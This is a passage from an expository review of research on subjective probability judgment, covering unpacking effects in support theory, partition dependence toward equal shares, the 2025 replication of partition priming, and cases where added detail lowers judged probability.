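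Forgetting is an even less plausible explanation in their next case. They described a 67-year-old retired farmer admitted to hospital with an uncomplicated heart attack, and asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University to each judge the probability of one of four outcomes. The average was 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living more than ten years. The four outcomes cover every possibility, yet the averages total 164 percent. The physicians can't have forgotten that a patient might live for a longer or shorter time. They also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take their own question as a hint that its outcome was likely.

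The excess disappeared when the question had only two possible answers. Of 149 fourth-year medical students in Toronto, half judged the probability that the same farmer would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the probability that he would die during it. The two groups' average judgments were 78 and 21 percent, which total 99. Like the options traders' judgments, this result is evidence against a general bias toward whatever outcome appears in the question.

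Changing the list also affected a treatment decision. Another 148 Toronto students read about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus who had a fever and a headache. They all read that many diagnoses were possible. Half saw only one example, sinusitis, which doesn't normally call for a brain scan. The rest also saw four conditions that were more serious, such as bleeding around the brain. Twenty percent of the first group recommended a CAT scan of the head, compared with 32 percent of the second.

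### Looking for a lost hunter

People who plan wilderness searches mark out a search area on a map, divide it into segments, and give each segment a probability of containing the missing person. The residual is everywhere outside the area, called "the rest of the world", which also gets a probability but no searchers. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference who had experience planning searches. They had helped to plan between 1 and 200 searches each, with an average of 26.

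Hill showed the planners a map of a wooded part of Nova Scotia where, in a fictional case, a 27-year-old deer hunter had gone missing. Lakes and streams enclosed most of the 29-square-kilometer search area, so there were few ways out. All the planners first judged how likely the hunter was to be inside the area and outside it. Then half of them considered five routes out of the area, one at a time, and judged how likely he was to have taken each. The other half judged how likely he was to be in each of five segments inside the area. Finally, everyone judged "inside" and "outside" again.

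Planners who had considered the routes raised their average estimate for "outside" from 19 to 22 percent, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16 to 14 percent. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the hypothesis they had just gone through in detail. Eight of these 11 were among the more experienced half. That split could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that practice removes the effect.

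The separate judgments of the routes were far more inflated. Planners who had just given "outside" 19 percent gave the five routes an average total of 72 percent. When they answered the single question again, their estimate rose to only 22 percent. This matches the difference between the strong explicit effect and the weak implicit one described in the previous section. A team would have put most of the probability outside the search area if it had added up the five routes, but would have changed its plan very little if it had asked the single question again.

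Even a small change in the starting probability can matter as a search goes on. Each time searchers cover a segment and find nobody, planners lower that segment's probability and raise the probability of everywhere else. Suppose searchers cover the whole area with a 70 percent chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and they don't find him. The probability that he is outside the area rises to 35 percent if it started at 14 percent, and to 48 percent if it started at 22 percent. At 48 percent, planners have about as much reason to look elsewhere as to search the same ground again.

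### Whether the longer list is more accurate

Listing more causes can correct for ones people had overlooked, or it can make their estimates too high. Estimates rise in both cases, so researchers have to compare them with how often the event actually occurs to tell which happened.

None of the experiments above was designed to test whether listing more causes makes estimates more accurate. In the fault-tree study, the "correct" share for "other" was what people said when they saw the full tree, and the study didn't compare it with a count of real breakdowns. The mechanics' full-tree answers can serve as a rough standard, since they had seen many broken cars. If those answers are right, the students who saw the full tree put about 15 of their 100 points in the wrong rows of the table, while those who saw the pruned tree put about 30 in the wrong rows. The full tree therefore seems to have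 helped overall, although the mechanics' answers may also depend on how it was drawn. For the battery, however, the students' estimate was closer to the mechanics' 41 percent when they saw the pruned tree, because pruning raised an estimate that was too low.

The lost hunter was hypothetical, so there is no true answer to compare with the planners' estimates. Hill notes that their changes of mind are hard to interpret without a way to tell whether their judgments improved. If unpacking raises an estimate, the higher number is closer to the truth only when the truth lies above the midpoint of the two. The planners' first answer was 19 percent and their five routes summed to 72 percent, which puts the midpoint at about 46 percent. The first answer was therefore better than the sum unless hunters in this situation leave the search area nearly half the time.

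There is some evidence that planners in real searches underestimate "the rest of the world". According to Hill, when searchers fail to find a lost person in reasonable time, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it. But this evidence comes from searches that went badly, and leaves out the many in which planners were right not to extend the area. Searchers also often walk past the person, so a team that gives too much weight to "outside" may abandon the right area too soon. Comparing the probabilities planners assigned before earlier searches with where people were found would be a much better test.

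The heart attack case comes closer to a real test of accuracy, because medical records show how often each outcome happens. Redelmeier and colleagues report that the physicians' average estimates for all four outcomes were higher than the published frequencies. Grouping the other three outcomes together had therefore made each estimate less accurate, and listing them separately would at least have moved it in the right direction. The published frequencies describe patients in general, however, and this patient had no complications, so the 69 percent estimate for surviving more than ten years may be less mistaken than it looks, while the 14 percent estimate for dying in hospital looks worse.

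The Toronto students' answers show that probabilities can add up correctly and still be inaccurate. Their two answers summed to almost exactly 100 percent, but the students gave the farmer a 21 percent chance of dying in hospital. That was further off than the Tel Aviv physicians' estimate of 14 percent, which was already above the published figure.

Deaths in the general population provide a wider range of known frequencies. In Tversky and Koehler's study, unpacking improved the estimate of natural deaths only because that estimate had been too low. The low estimate fits a pattern that Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) reported in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, which found that people tend to underestimate common causes of death and overestimate rare ones. If the pattern also holds for broad categories, unpacking should usually improve estimates of common events and worsen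 estimates of rare ones. There will be exceptions, since the same paper found that people overestimate some causes relative to others that are equally frequent.

In the estimates that Slovic and colleagues tabulate, participants put the number of Americans who die of disease each year at about 89,000, when the true figure was about 1.7 million. Their estimates for heart disease, cancer and stroke add up to about 76,000, but these three killed almost 1.3 million. With errors this large, it hardly matters whether one uses the estimate for the whole category or adds up the parts, because listing causes separately might raise the total by a quarter or a half, when it would need to be about twenty times higher.

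The participants' estimates for four rare causes of death, smallpox, measles, whooping cough and polio, add up to 415 deaths a year, while the true total was 37. Nobody judged the four diseases as a group, so there is no packed estimate to compare with this sum. But any single estimate for the group between 4 and 414 would have been wrong by a smaller factor.

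## How the number of categories pulls judgments toward equal shares

The number of lines on a form can change people's answers even if they forget nothing, which may partly explain the pruned fault tree results. Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people start by giving each line an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little.

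### The two steps

Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's probability judgments leaned toward equal shares for whichever set of categories they saw. They conjecture that people first assign each of n categories a probability of 1/n, the ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know about the categories, so their answers stay too close together.

Equal shares are a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the options. If ten people enter a competition and a judge has heard of none of them, one in ten is a fair estimate of each person's chance. Equal shares make less sense when somebody has picked the categories for convenience. Suppose an analyst asks a farmer about next summer's rainfall and offers three ranges: under 100 mm, 100 to 200 mm, and over 200 mm. An equal split puts one third of the probability above 200 mm. If the ranges are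 instead under 200 mm, 200 to 300 mm, and over 300 mm, an equal split puts two thirds above 200 mm. Even a farmer who knows a good deal about rain will give a wetter forecast with the second set of ranges if he adjusts too little from an equal split. Fox and Clemen found the effect both for separate events and for continuous quantities such as rainfall.

Statisticians who ask experts for probabilities call the tendency to spread probability evenly across categories "range frequency". Experts who do this give too little probability to the categories they think likely and too much to the others (*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, 2021).

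### Two formulas for the compromise

The simplest way to write the compromise is as a weighted average:

P = λS + (1 − λ)/n

P is the judged probability of one category, and S is the probability the judge would give on the evidence alone. The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, for someone who ignores the evidence and answers 1/n, to 1, for someone unaffected by the number of categories. If an event covers several categories, its equal share is that number divided by n.

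The late friend from the first section shows how this works. The invented answers for "work" were 40 percent on the two-line form and 25 percent on the five-line form. They fit the formula if the evidence alone suggests 30 percent and the judge gives it half the weight:

- Two lines: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40 percent
- Five lines: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 percent

The pull on the 30 percent estimate is upward on the two-line form, where an equal share is 50 percent, and downward on the five-line form, where an equal share is 20 percent. The formula also gives every category at least (1 − λ)/n, however weak the evidence for it. This minimum matters most when the true probability is small.

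In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2019) derive a weighted average of this kind from a model in which people have a noisy impression of the right answer. Because of the noise, people adjust their impression toward a default, and they rely on the default more when the noise is greater. Enke and Graeber assume that the ignorance prior influences the default in unfamiliar situations.

A second formula makes the same compromise in odds, by multiplying instead of adding:

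P/(1 − P) = (n_A/n_B)^(1−λ) × (evidence odds)^λ

Here n_A is the number of categories that belong to the event and n_B is the number that don't. In support theory, the evidence odds are the support for the event divided by the support for its alternative, so setting λ to 1 gives the theory's original formula. In the dinner example, the evidence odds for "work" are 30 to 70, or 0.43, whose square root is about 0.65. With two lines, n_A/n_B is 1, so the judged odds are 0.65, a probability of 40 percent. With five lines, n_A/n_B is 1/4, whose square root is 1/2, so the judged odds halve to 0.33, a probability of 25 percent.

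The formulas give the same result here to the nearest percentage point, but they differ when the evidence points to a probability of around one percent. A later section works through that case.

### Another look at the fault tree

The linear formula allows a rough check on how much of the fault-tree result equal shares can explain. Students who saw the full tree put 47 percent on the faults that belonged under "all other problems" on the pruned tree. The pruned tree had four lines, so an equal share was 25 percent. A compromise between the two should fall between 25 and 47 percent, but students who saw the pruned tree gave 14 percent.

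The 47 percent may itself be too high, because those faults had four of the seven lines on the full tree, which makes their equal share 57 percent. But even allowing for this, if the students gave equal shares the same weight on both trees, the formula can't produce an answer below about 21 percent for the pruned tree. Their actual answer was lower, so they must also have neglected the missing branches.

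Fox and Clemen, by contrast, argue that the older explanations (forgotten causes, ambiguous categories and trust in whoever wrote the list) can't fully account for partition dependence. Both claims can be true, since pruning a fault tree both hides causes and changes the number of categories.

### The wording experiments of 2003

The questions about Sunday's weather avoid this problem because they change the categories without naming or hiding anything. They come from the first study in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Ding and Feldman report its results alongside those of the later studies.

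The first study had 94 participants, who also answered questions about a college lacrosse title and about which share price would rise most. Some saw a two-way wording, which presented the event as either happening or not. The others saw a many-way wording, which presented it as one of n possible outcomes. Under the many-way wording, 49 percent of answers matched the equal share, 1/n, compared with 19 percent under the two-way wording. Answers of one half were more common under the two-way wording, at 19 percent compared with 8 percent.

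In all three questions the many-way wording suggested a lower number, so that style of question might simply lower people's estimates. To test this, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of next week would fall on a weekday. Equal shares would give one half for "weekday or weekend" and five sevenths for the seven separate days, so the many-way wording should raise the estimate this time. The average was 61 percent with the two-way wording and 72 percent with the many-way wording.

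Another study gave people some evidence, a letter of recommendation for K.T., who was one of 100 applicants for 10 jobs at a company. The letter described her as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chances of getting an offer was 40 percent under the two-way wording and 23 percent under the many-way wording. Equal shares would have been 50 and 10 percent, so both groups took the letter into account but were still influenced by the wording.

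The two-step account may not explain the large number of exact matches, because if everyone started at 1/n and adjusted a little, few answers should land exactly on 1/n. Perhaps about half of the people reported the equal share and the rest ignored it. The linear formula would then fit the group's average just as well, with 1 − λ as the proportion who reported the equal share, so a good fit to averages doesn't show that any one person adjusted from 1/n.

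Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count* describes how people typically judge probabilities when new information rules out some possibilities. They divide the situation into possibilities they treat as interchangeable, cross out the ones the information excludes, and stop after counting what remains. The Monty Hall problem is a well-known case where this fails. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Two doors remain, so most people think the first choice has a one-half chance of being right. The chance is still one third, because the host could always find an empty door to open.

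### The 2025 replication

Ding and Feldman's 603 participants each answered every question in one style of wording, in random order. In the original research, each study had different participants. Ding and Feldman replaced General Motors with IBM because General Motors had left the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, and they replaced Illinois with Michigan because Illinois no longer played in the lacrosse league. They also told participants that the league had seven teams.

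The table shows the median answers. The last column uses the linear formula to calculate the average weight on equal shares, 1 − λ. This weight is the gap between the two groups' mean answers divided by the gap between the two equal shares. For the Sunday question, the means were 31.9 and 26.7 percent. The gap of 5.3 points is 15 percent of the 35.7 points between one half and one seventh.

| Event | Equal share, two-way / many-way | Median, two-way wording | Median, many-way wording | Implied weight on equal shares |
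| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 23.75% | 15% | 15% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| IBM's share price rises most | 50% / 3% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% | 71% | 47% |
| The applicant gets a job | 50% / 10% | 70% | 50% | 31% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction. The differences for the Sunday, weekday and job questions were statistically significant on both of Ding and Feldman's tests. The lacrosse difference was significant on their main test (p = 0.021) but not when they compared means (p = 0.075). The IBM difference was not significant on either test.

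The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003. The weekday effect fell from 0.87 to 0.48 standard deviations, while the job effect fell less, from 0.47 to 0.40. For the first three questions, Ding and Feldman could reconstruct only one combined figure, 0.55, from the original report. The new effects for those questions were 0.25 for Sunday, 0.15 for lacrosse and 0.08 for IBM.

The weights in the last column are probably too low, because they assume that everyone thought in the categories suggested by the wording, and many people didn't. In the Sunday question, 34 percent of those who saw the two-way wording still answered within five points of one seventh, compared with 48 percent of those who saw the many-way wording. Someone who thinks of the seven days under either wording will give the same answer to both, even if she relies entirely on equal shares.

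Something similar may have happened with IBM. About 41 percent of each group answered within five percentage points of 1/30, so the wording seems not to have affected how many people counted the other companies. Among participants who got the IBM question first, the mean was 22 percent under the two-way wording and 14 percent under the many-way one. On one test but not the other, this difference passed the strict threshold Ding and Feldman had set for follow-up analyses. Participants who had already answered other questions showed no difference, perhaps because they had become used to counting alternatives. However, Ding and Feldman conclude that any effect of order was very small.

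The IBM question is the closest of the five to a judgment about a rare event, but its result is hard to interpret. The median was twice as high under the two-way wording, and a doubling matters for a small probability. But the means were 19.8 and 18.0 percent, and the difference in the groups' answers could be chance (p = 0.092). The study could reliably detect an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a real one of 0.08. Both means were also more than five times the equal share of 1/30, or about 3 percent, so a pull toward that share can't explain why people overrated IBM's chances so much.

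Ding and Feldman also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, and the two answers generally added up to about 100 percent. But under the many-way wording of the IBM question, the answers averaged 18 percent for the event happening and 76 percent for it not happening, a total of about 94 percent.

The job question counts against the idea that evidence protects people from the pull toward equal shares. Participants knew more about K.T. than about next Sunday's weather, yet the implied weight on equal shares was twice as large. But ten in a hundred is also the real rate at which the company makes offers. Wording that sets K.T. among the other applicants may remind people of that rate, which they should be using, so part of the drop from 70 to 50 percent may reflect better reasoning.

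The same is true of the Sunday question. Without a forecast, each day is about equally likely to be the hottest, so one seventh is a good answer, much better than one half. In these experiments, the many-way wording usually moved people toward a more defensible number. That advantage depends on the categories being interchangeable, like the days of a week. The causes of a car breakdown or a war are not interchangeable, so nobody can say which equal share would be the right place to start.

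### Whether choices change too

The original research also had participants choose between $10 for certain and a bet that paid $50 if one company's shares rose more than any other's in the Dow Jones. On average, the bet pays more than $10 if the probability is above 20 percent, so it should appeal to someone who starts from one half but not to someone who starts from 1/30. In 2003, 23 percent took the bet under the two-way wording and 11 percent under the many-way wording. In the replication, the figures were 21 and 24 percent, a difference that runs opposite to the prediction and could easily be due to chance.

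The replication's betting result is weak evidence that partition dependence doesn't affect decisions. The bet was about IBM, the one event for which the wording had no reliable effect on estimates. If people's estimates don't change, there is no reason for their bets to change. Some of the original participants also had a chance of being paid according to their choice, while everyone in the replication got a fixed fee.

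Evidence from other kinds of choice is mixed. Ding and Feldman describe an experiment in which people took candies from three bowls that together held four kinds. People spread their choices across the bowls as well as the kinds. One attempt to repeat the experiment, with children and adults, found no effect of the bowls, but Li and Feldman replicated the original result.

### Confidence

If people fall back on equal shares because they are unsure, those who are less sure should do it more. Enke and Graeber tested this with gambles whose odds were known. They asked people how much a gamble was worth to them, then how certain they were of that valuation. A ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning raised the valuation by about 6.5 percent of the prize among people who were completely certain, but by only about 3.4 percent among those at the top of the uncertainty scale.

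Enke and Graeber then changed the number of categories. In one version of a gamble, an urn held 80 red balls, which paid $20, and 20 blue balls, which paid nothing. The other version kept the red balls but split the 20 losing balls among nine colors. The chance of winning was 80 percent in both, but the equal share for red fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. The experiment had 300 participants and used a range of winning chances. The extra colors lowered people's valuations by about 10 percent of the prize. Since the equal share had moved by 40 percentage points, this implies that people put a weight of about a quarter on equal shares. People who were less certain of their valuations responded more strongly to the extra colors.

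This is better evidence than a questionnaire about real events can provide, because the participants knew the exact number of balls and so could not have taken the extra colors as a hint about the odds. Random guessing can't explain the result either, because guesses spread between nothing and the full prize would have averaged the same with two colors as with ten. But the ten-color version also unpacks losing into nine named outcomes, and support theory would predict lower valuations for that reason too. When the gambles involved losing money, the effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because those answers were noisier. Enke and Graeber also found the pull toward equal shares in a belief task, where people judged which of two bags a computer had drawn colored balls from.

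Something else, such as carelessness, could also explain the link between uncertainty and bias. Enke and Graeber (2023) therefore made some problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions. People became less certain, and their answers moved closer to the middle. The researchers take no position on whether the bias comes from the underlying noise or from people's awareness that they might be wrong.

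They found that people were more certain about gambles with very high or very low odds than about those in between. λ may therefore vary with the probability, which would complicate the linear formula and could make the pull weaker for rare events. But these participants were told the odds, and someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster without that information may be much less certain.

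Ding and Feldman cite *Between ignorance and truth* (2006), by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, for its earlier work on how expertise and confidence influence ignorance priors.

People who are unsure of a probability can express their doubt by giving a range. Smithson and Segale (2009), in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, asked people without special training for a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. These ranges also depended on the partition. But when the wording suggested one set of categories and the problem clearly called for another, some people widened their range to include both answers. For the Sunday question, that would mean a range from about 14 to 50 percent. An analyst could see from this range, but not from a single figure of 25 percent, that the person is torn between two ways of dividing the possibilities.

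### Markets and money

Prediction markets give people a reason to correct one another's mistakes. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. If partition dependence makes a contract too expensive, better-informed traders can profit by selling it.

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for the bias in four sets of data. In one experiment, as summarized by The Journalist's Resource, people bet on NBA basketball and the football World Cup. When a range of outcomes was divided into smaller intervals, their probabilities for the intervals added up to more than the probability of the comparable undivided range. The median excess was 20 percentage points for the NBA and 15 for the World Cup. These sums may also include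 the explicit subadditivity described by support theory, so they don't measure the pull of equal shares alone.

The other two sets of data came from real markets. In one, a market in economic derivatives, traders bet on the value of official economic statistics. The market's forecasts were adequate overall but leaned toward equal probabilities for all the events on offer. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the research covered well-informed traders at major financial institutions and nine years of horse races.

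In horse racing, the equal share is one divided by the number of runners. Suppose the evidence gives a long shot a 4 percent chance, and bettors put a weight of 10 percent on equal shares. Under the linear formula, they will judge its chance to be 5.6 percent in a race with five horses and 4.4 percent in a race with twelve. In the betting data, bettors did judge long shots more likely to win when there were fewer horses.

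Races with few runners may differ from large ones in other ways, and bettors may back long shots for the thrill of a big payout. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that something else might explain any one of their four results, but argue that no rival explanation accounts for all of them. That is a reasonable argument for taking the bias seriously, although the results could have different causes in different markets. The experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers chose how to divide the outcomes.

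Such an error can persist because traders in a single market usually all see the same categories, and prices that lean toward equal shares can still add up to 100 percent. To profit from the error, a trader would need estimates of the true probabilities that are more accurate than the market's prices. If one market sold a contract on a whole range and another sold contracts on its pieces, a trader could profit without better estimates by buying the whole, selling the pieces and keeping the difference.

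The bias therefore still occurs when people have money at stake. These results don't show whether money weakens it, because testing that would require asking similar people the same question with and without payment for accuracy.

### Knowledge of the subject

The evidence that knowledge reduces the bias is more direct. In two of their five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject. In the formulas, more knowledge corresponds to a higher λ, since a person with better evidence has less reason to fall back on equal shares.

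In their last study, leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible too. This is consistent with the other two studies, because decision analysts specialize in eliciting and using probabilities, not in the subject of a particular question. It suggests that training in probability is not enough protection.

Experience in a field doesn't fully protect against this effect either, at least for choices. Ding and Feldman cite a study in which recruiters saw job applicants grouped by gender, nationality or university. The recruiters tended to choose people who varied more on whichever characteristic was used to group them, and experienced human resources professionals did the same.

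Fox and Clemen's results matter for anyone who designs a questionnaire for experts, because analysts have much freedom in choosing the categories. The choice of categories is likely to affect the answers most on the questions the experts know least about.

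## When more detail lowers the judgment

In support theory, naming the parts of an event can raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have found lists that do lower it. Many of these lists name weak examples, such as uncommon diseases in a question about death from disease. Such lists matter for small probabilities because the ways a very rare event could happen often sound far-fetched when spelled out.

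### Weak examples

In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues compared general, or "packed", descriptions of events with descriptions that named a few examples and ended in a catch-all. Typical examples made no difference, but atypical ones lowered the judged probability. For example, people considered death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease".

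An earlier experiment, reported in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), shows roughly how large the drop is. The participants were 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Some students saw "tarantulas or some other types of pets" instead, and others saw "horses or some other types of pets". Two more groups answered the packed question, which named no animal, after spending a minute memorizing a list of words that included either tarantulas or horses. The table gives the averages over seven such questions.

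| Version of the question | Average judgment |
| --- | --- |
| Packed | 56.2% |
| Names a strong example (tarantulas) | 57.3% |
| Names a weak example (horses) | 44.6% |
| Packed, after memorizing the strong example | 55.1% |
| Packed, after memorizing the weak example | 55.0% |

Only the version that named a weak example differed clearly from the packed question. Memorizing the same example had almost no effect, so having horses in mind wasn't enough to lower the estimate unless the question itself mentioned them. But seven questions are a small sample, and some of the differences were much less clear when the researchers compared questions instead of students, so the drop may depend a good deal on the topic.

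An atypical example can still be strong evidence for the event in the question. Tarantulas, for instance, are unusual pets but an obvious thing for a child to hate. Sloman and colleagues treated typicality and support as separate properties. According to *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, Sloman and colleagues found that atypical examples lower a judgment when they offer less support than the examples people would have thought of, and raise it when they offer more. Estimates of how long a task will take show a similar pattern. In *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014) found that unpacking a task could lengthen, shorten or not affect the estimate, and that naming long, atypical components lengthened it.

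An unusual scenario therefore won't necessarily lower an estimate. If it is unusual but convincing, it should raise it.

### How support could fall

Sloman and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that people interpret categories narrowly. Someone who hears "a disease" thinks of a few typical diseases, perhaps cancer and heart disease, so naming those two has little effect on their judgment. Naming cirrhosis makes them think of it, possibly in place of cancer.

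The pet study by Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggests three changes to support theory that would allow support to fall. To compare them, suppose a packed event and its alternative each have a support of 10, so the event's judged probability is 50 percent. The question then names a weak example with a support of 2. If people simply add its support, as in the original theory, the event gets 12/22, or 55 percent. The three changes work as follows:

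- A weak example could have negative support. If it takes away 2, the event gets 8/18, or 44 percent.
- People could average support instead of adding it. The average of 10 and 2 is 6, so the event gets 6/16, or 38 percent.
- The weak example could replace a better one. If it takes the place of an example that contributed 4, the event again gets 8/18, or 44 percent.

Averaging can also explain a more blatant error, judging "A or B" less likely than A alone. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reports average judgments from an experiment by Fisk in which participants judged the probability of each of two events and the probability that at least one of them was true.

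| Pair of events | More likely event | Less likely event | Either event | Simple average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both likely | 80% | 62% | 75% | 71% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 73% | 23% | 59% | 48% |
| Both unlikely | 36% | 14% | 27% | 25% |

The "either" column should never be lower than the "more likely" column, but it is lower in every row. The answers are slightly above the simple average, as if people averaged the two events' probabilities but gave more weight to the more likely one. Replacement doesn't easily explain this, because the question names both events and has no catch-all whose usual examples people could overlook.

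But people don't always average. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite an experiment by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood about Linda, the outspoken woman from the conjunction studies. Participants considered "journalist" better supported than "journalist or realtor", but they didn't make this error when asked about a randomly selected American. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average when they judge how well a description fits, and add when they think about how often something happens. If so, a weak scenario is more likely to lower an estimate for an event with no track record, because people have no frequencies to add.

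### Similar and diverse examples

Two lists whose examples are equally strong can still produce different answers. In experiments by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Italian participants judged the probability of events such as a businessman traveling to a European city in the next month. One group saw a list of similar cities (Warsaw, Budapest and Prague), and another saw a diverse list (Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki). The researchers used pilot studies to match the examples for typicality and support. Over twelve questions, 131 people gave the diverse lists an average of about 54 percent and the similar lists about 49 percent. A smaller pilot experiment found a similar gap, with the packed descriptions in between.

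The researchers expected this because of earlier work on how people generalize. People more readily believe that all animals have some anatomical feature when told that tigers, chimps and mice have it than when told that tigers, lions and jaguars do. Big cats are only a small part of the animal kingdom. Similarly, a list of three eastern European cities may keep people's attention on eastern Europe.

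The list might also have changed what people thought the question meant. To check this, Hadjichristidis and colleagues told 102 other participants that Paolo had predicted Maria would vacation in one of three named countries "or some other European country". The participants decided whether facts such as a trip to Spain supported his prediction. The test covered all twelve categories, and the list changed how participants read three of them, including "present" and "family activity". The diversity effect in the earlier experiments was about as strong for the other nine categories, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

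The question was even harder to misread in a lottery experiment. Participants imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and a person who had bought every ticket above number 50. Some judged the probability that this person would win with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any of their other tickets. For others, the listed tickets were 57, 74 and 89. The chance of winning is one half in both versions, but on a scale from 1 to 6, the average judgment was 3.68 with the similar numbers and 3.98 with the diverse ones.

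Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people may judge an outcome by how close it comes to one of the listed examples. The lottery numbers fit this idea well. The person's fifty tickets are on average about 4 numbers from the nearest named ticket in the diverse list, compared with about 11 in the similar list. Any winning ticket a participant imagines will therefore usually be closer to a number in the diverse list.

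In an experiment with 494 participants, those who saw a diverse list thought of slightly more kinds of examples, but this didn't account for their higher probability judgments. They named examples from an average of 2.99 subcategories, compared with 2.76.

### When a description becomes harder to process

Redden and Frederick found that detail can also lower a judgment by making a description harder to process, which people take as a sign that the event is unlikely. For example, "a two, a four or a six" takes more effort to read than "an even number", but it doesn't remind people of anything new because everyone knows which numbers on a die are even. They found that unpacking was especially likely to lower judgments when people could already think of the details easily. When a list names something people had overlooked, the reminder raises their estimate and the extra difficulty lowers it,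 so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

A similar trade-off may occur when people think up the causes themselves. Biswas, Keller and Burman, in *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012), found that consumers who imagined reasons a product might fail judged failure more likely than those who imagined none. But as people imagined more reasons, their estimates first rose and then fell. This may be because reasons become harder to think of after the first few, and people conclude from the difficulty that there can't be many.

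Lists can also mislead people who already have all the probabilities they need. In experiments described in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, some participants read that an outcome had a 58 percent chance, while others read about several ways it could happen, whose much lower probabilities added up to 58 percent. The second group judged the outcome less likely. In one experiment, the effect was strong among people who didn't mention the total when they explained their answers, and absent among those who did. Because participants were given the probabilities, this effect doesn't show that people who produce their own estimates make the same mistake.

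### When two opposite answers total less than 100 percent

Under the original support theory, the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite must total 100 percent. The judgments of the options traders and attorneys in the earlier studies came close to that total. But Idson and colleagues cite experiments by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) in which the totals fell short. Hadjichristidis and colleagues see those experiments as independent evidence that weak support can produce superadditivity.

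Suppose someone knows that one of two remote rivers is longer, but knows nothing else about them. Asked how likely it is that the first is longer, she finds no reason to think so and says 40 percent. She says 40 percent again when asked about the second, so her answers total 80 percent. Support theory can't produce this result, because it assigns each river a probability of one half when the evidence for both is equally weak. She seems to have judged the evidence for each river partly on its own.

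Idson and colleagues therefore revised the theory's equation so that people can treat the hypothesis in the question differently from its alternative. A simple way to see the effect is to multiply the alternative's support by a weight. If each side has a support of 10 and the alternative's weight is 1.5, each answer is 10/25, or 40 percent, and the total is 80. If the weight is 0.5, each answer is 10/15, or 67 percent, and the total is 133. (This weight is an illustration, not their equation.)

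They tested the original and revised equations by using ratings of the evidence for and against a statement to predict the probabilities people gave, and the revised equation predicted better. Some of that advantage is expected because the revised equation is more flexible, but the original can't explain totals that systematically differ from 100 percent. In some designs the same person gave both answers, and in others different people did, so the result doesn't rest only on comparisons between groups.

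### Sampling hypotheses one at a time

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, try to explain with a single process why more detail sometimes raises a judgment and sometimes lowers it. They argue that people can't consider every possibility, so they move from one to another and judge an event by how often it comes to mind. The wording of the question influences where they start.

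In their model, a person thinks of a new possibility and compares it with her current one. If the new one is more probable, she moves to it. If it is less probable, she moves with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, so if it is half as probable, she moves half of the time. She needs to know only this ratio to make each move. Her answer will be right after enough steps, but after only a few it still depends on where she started.

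In an invented example, a man has died, and the evidence gives a 45 percent probability to a heart attack, 5 percent to liver disease, 25 percent to a car crash and 25 percent to a fall. Disease is therefore 50 percent likely. A person judging the cause starts with one of these and is equally likely to consider each of the other three next. If the question makes her start with a heart attack, the chance that she is thinking of a disease after one step is 63 percent, because she often rejects the less probable alternatives. If she starts with liver disease, the chance is only 33 percent, because she accepts whatever she considers next, and two of the three other causes are accidents. After a second step, the two chances are 53 and 48 percent.

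The starting point quickly loses its influence here because she can jump to any cause. Dasgupta and colleagues assume instead that people mostly move from one possibility to a similar one, which would make the influence last longer.

This changes support theory considerably, because support now depends on which possibilities people happen to consider, rather than being fixed by the description. The model also predicts more bias when people have less time to think. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both subadditivity and superadditivity in one type of experiment by changing how typical the named examples were. Their tests of time pressure and mental load only partly confirmed the predictions.

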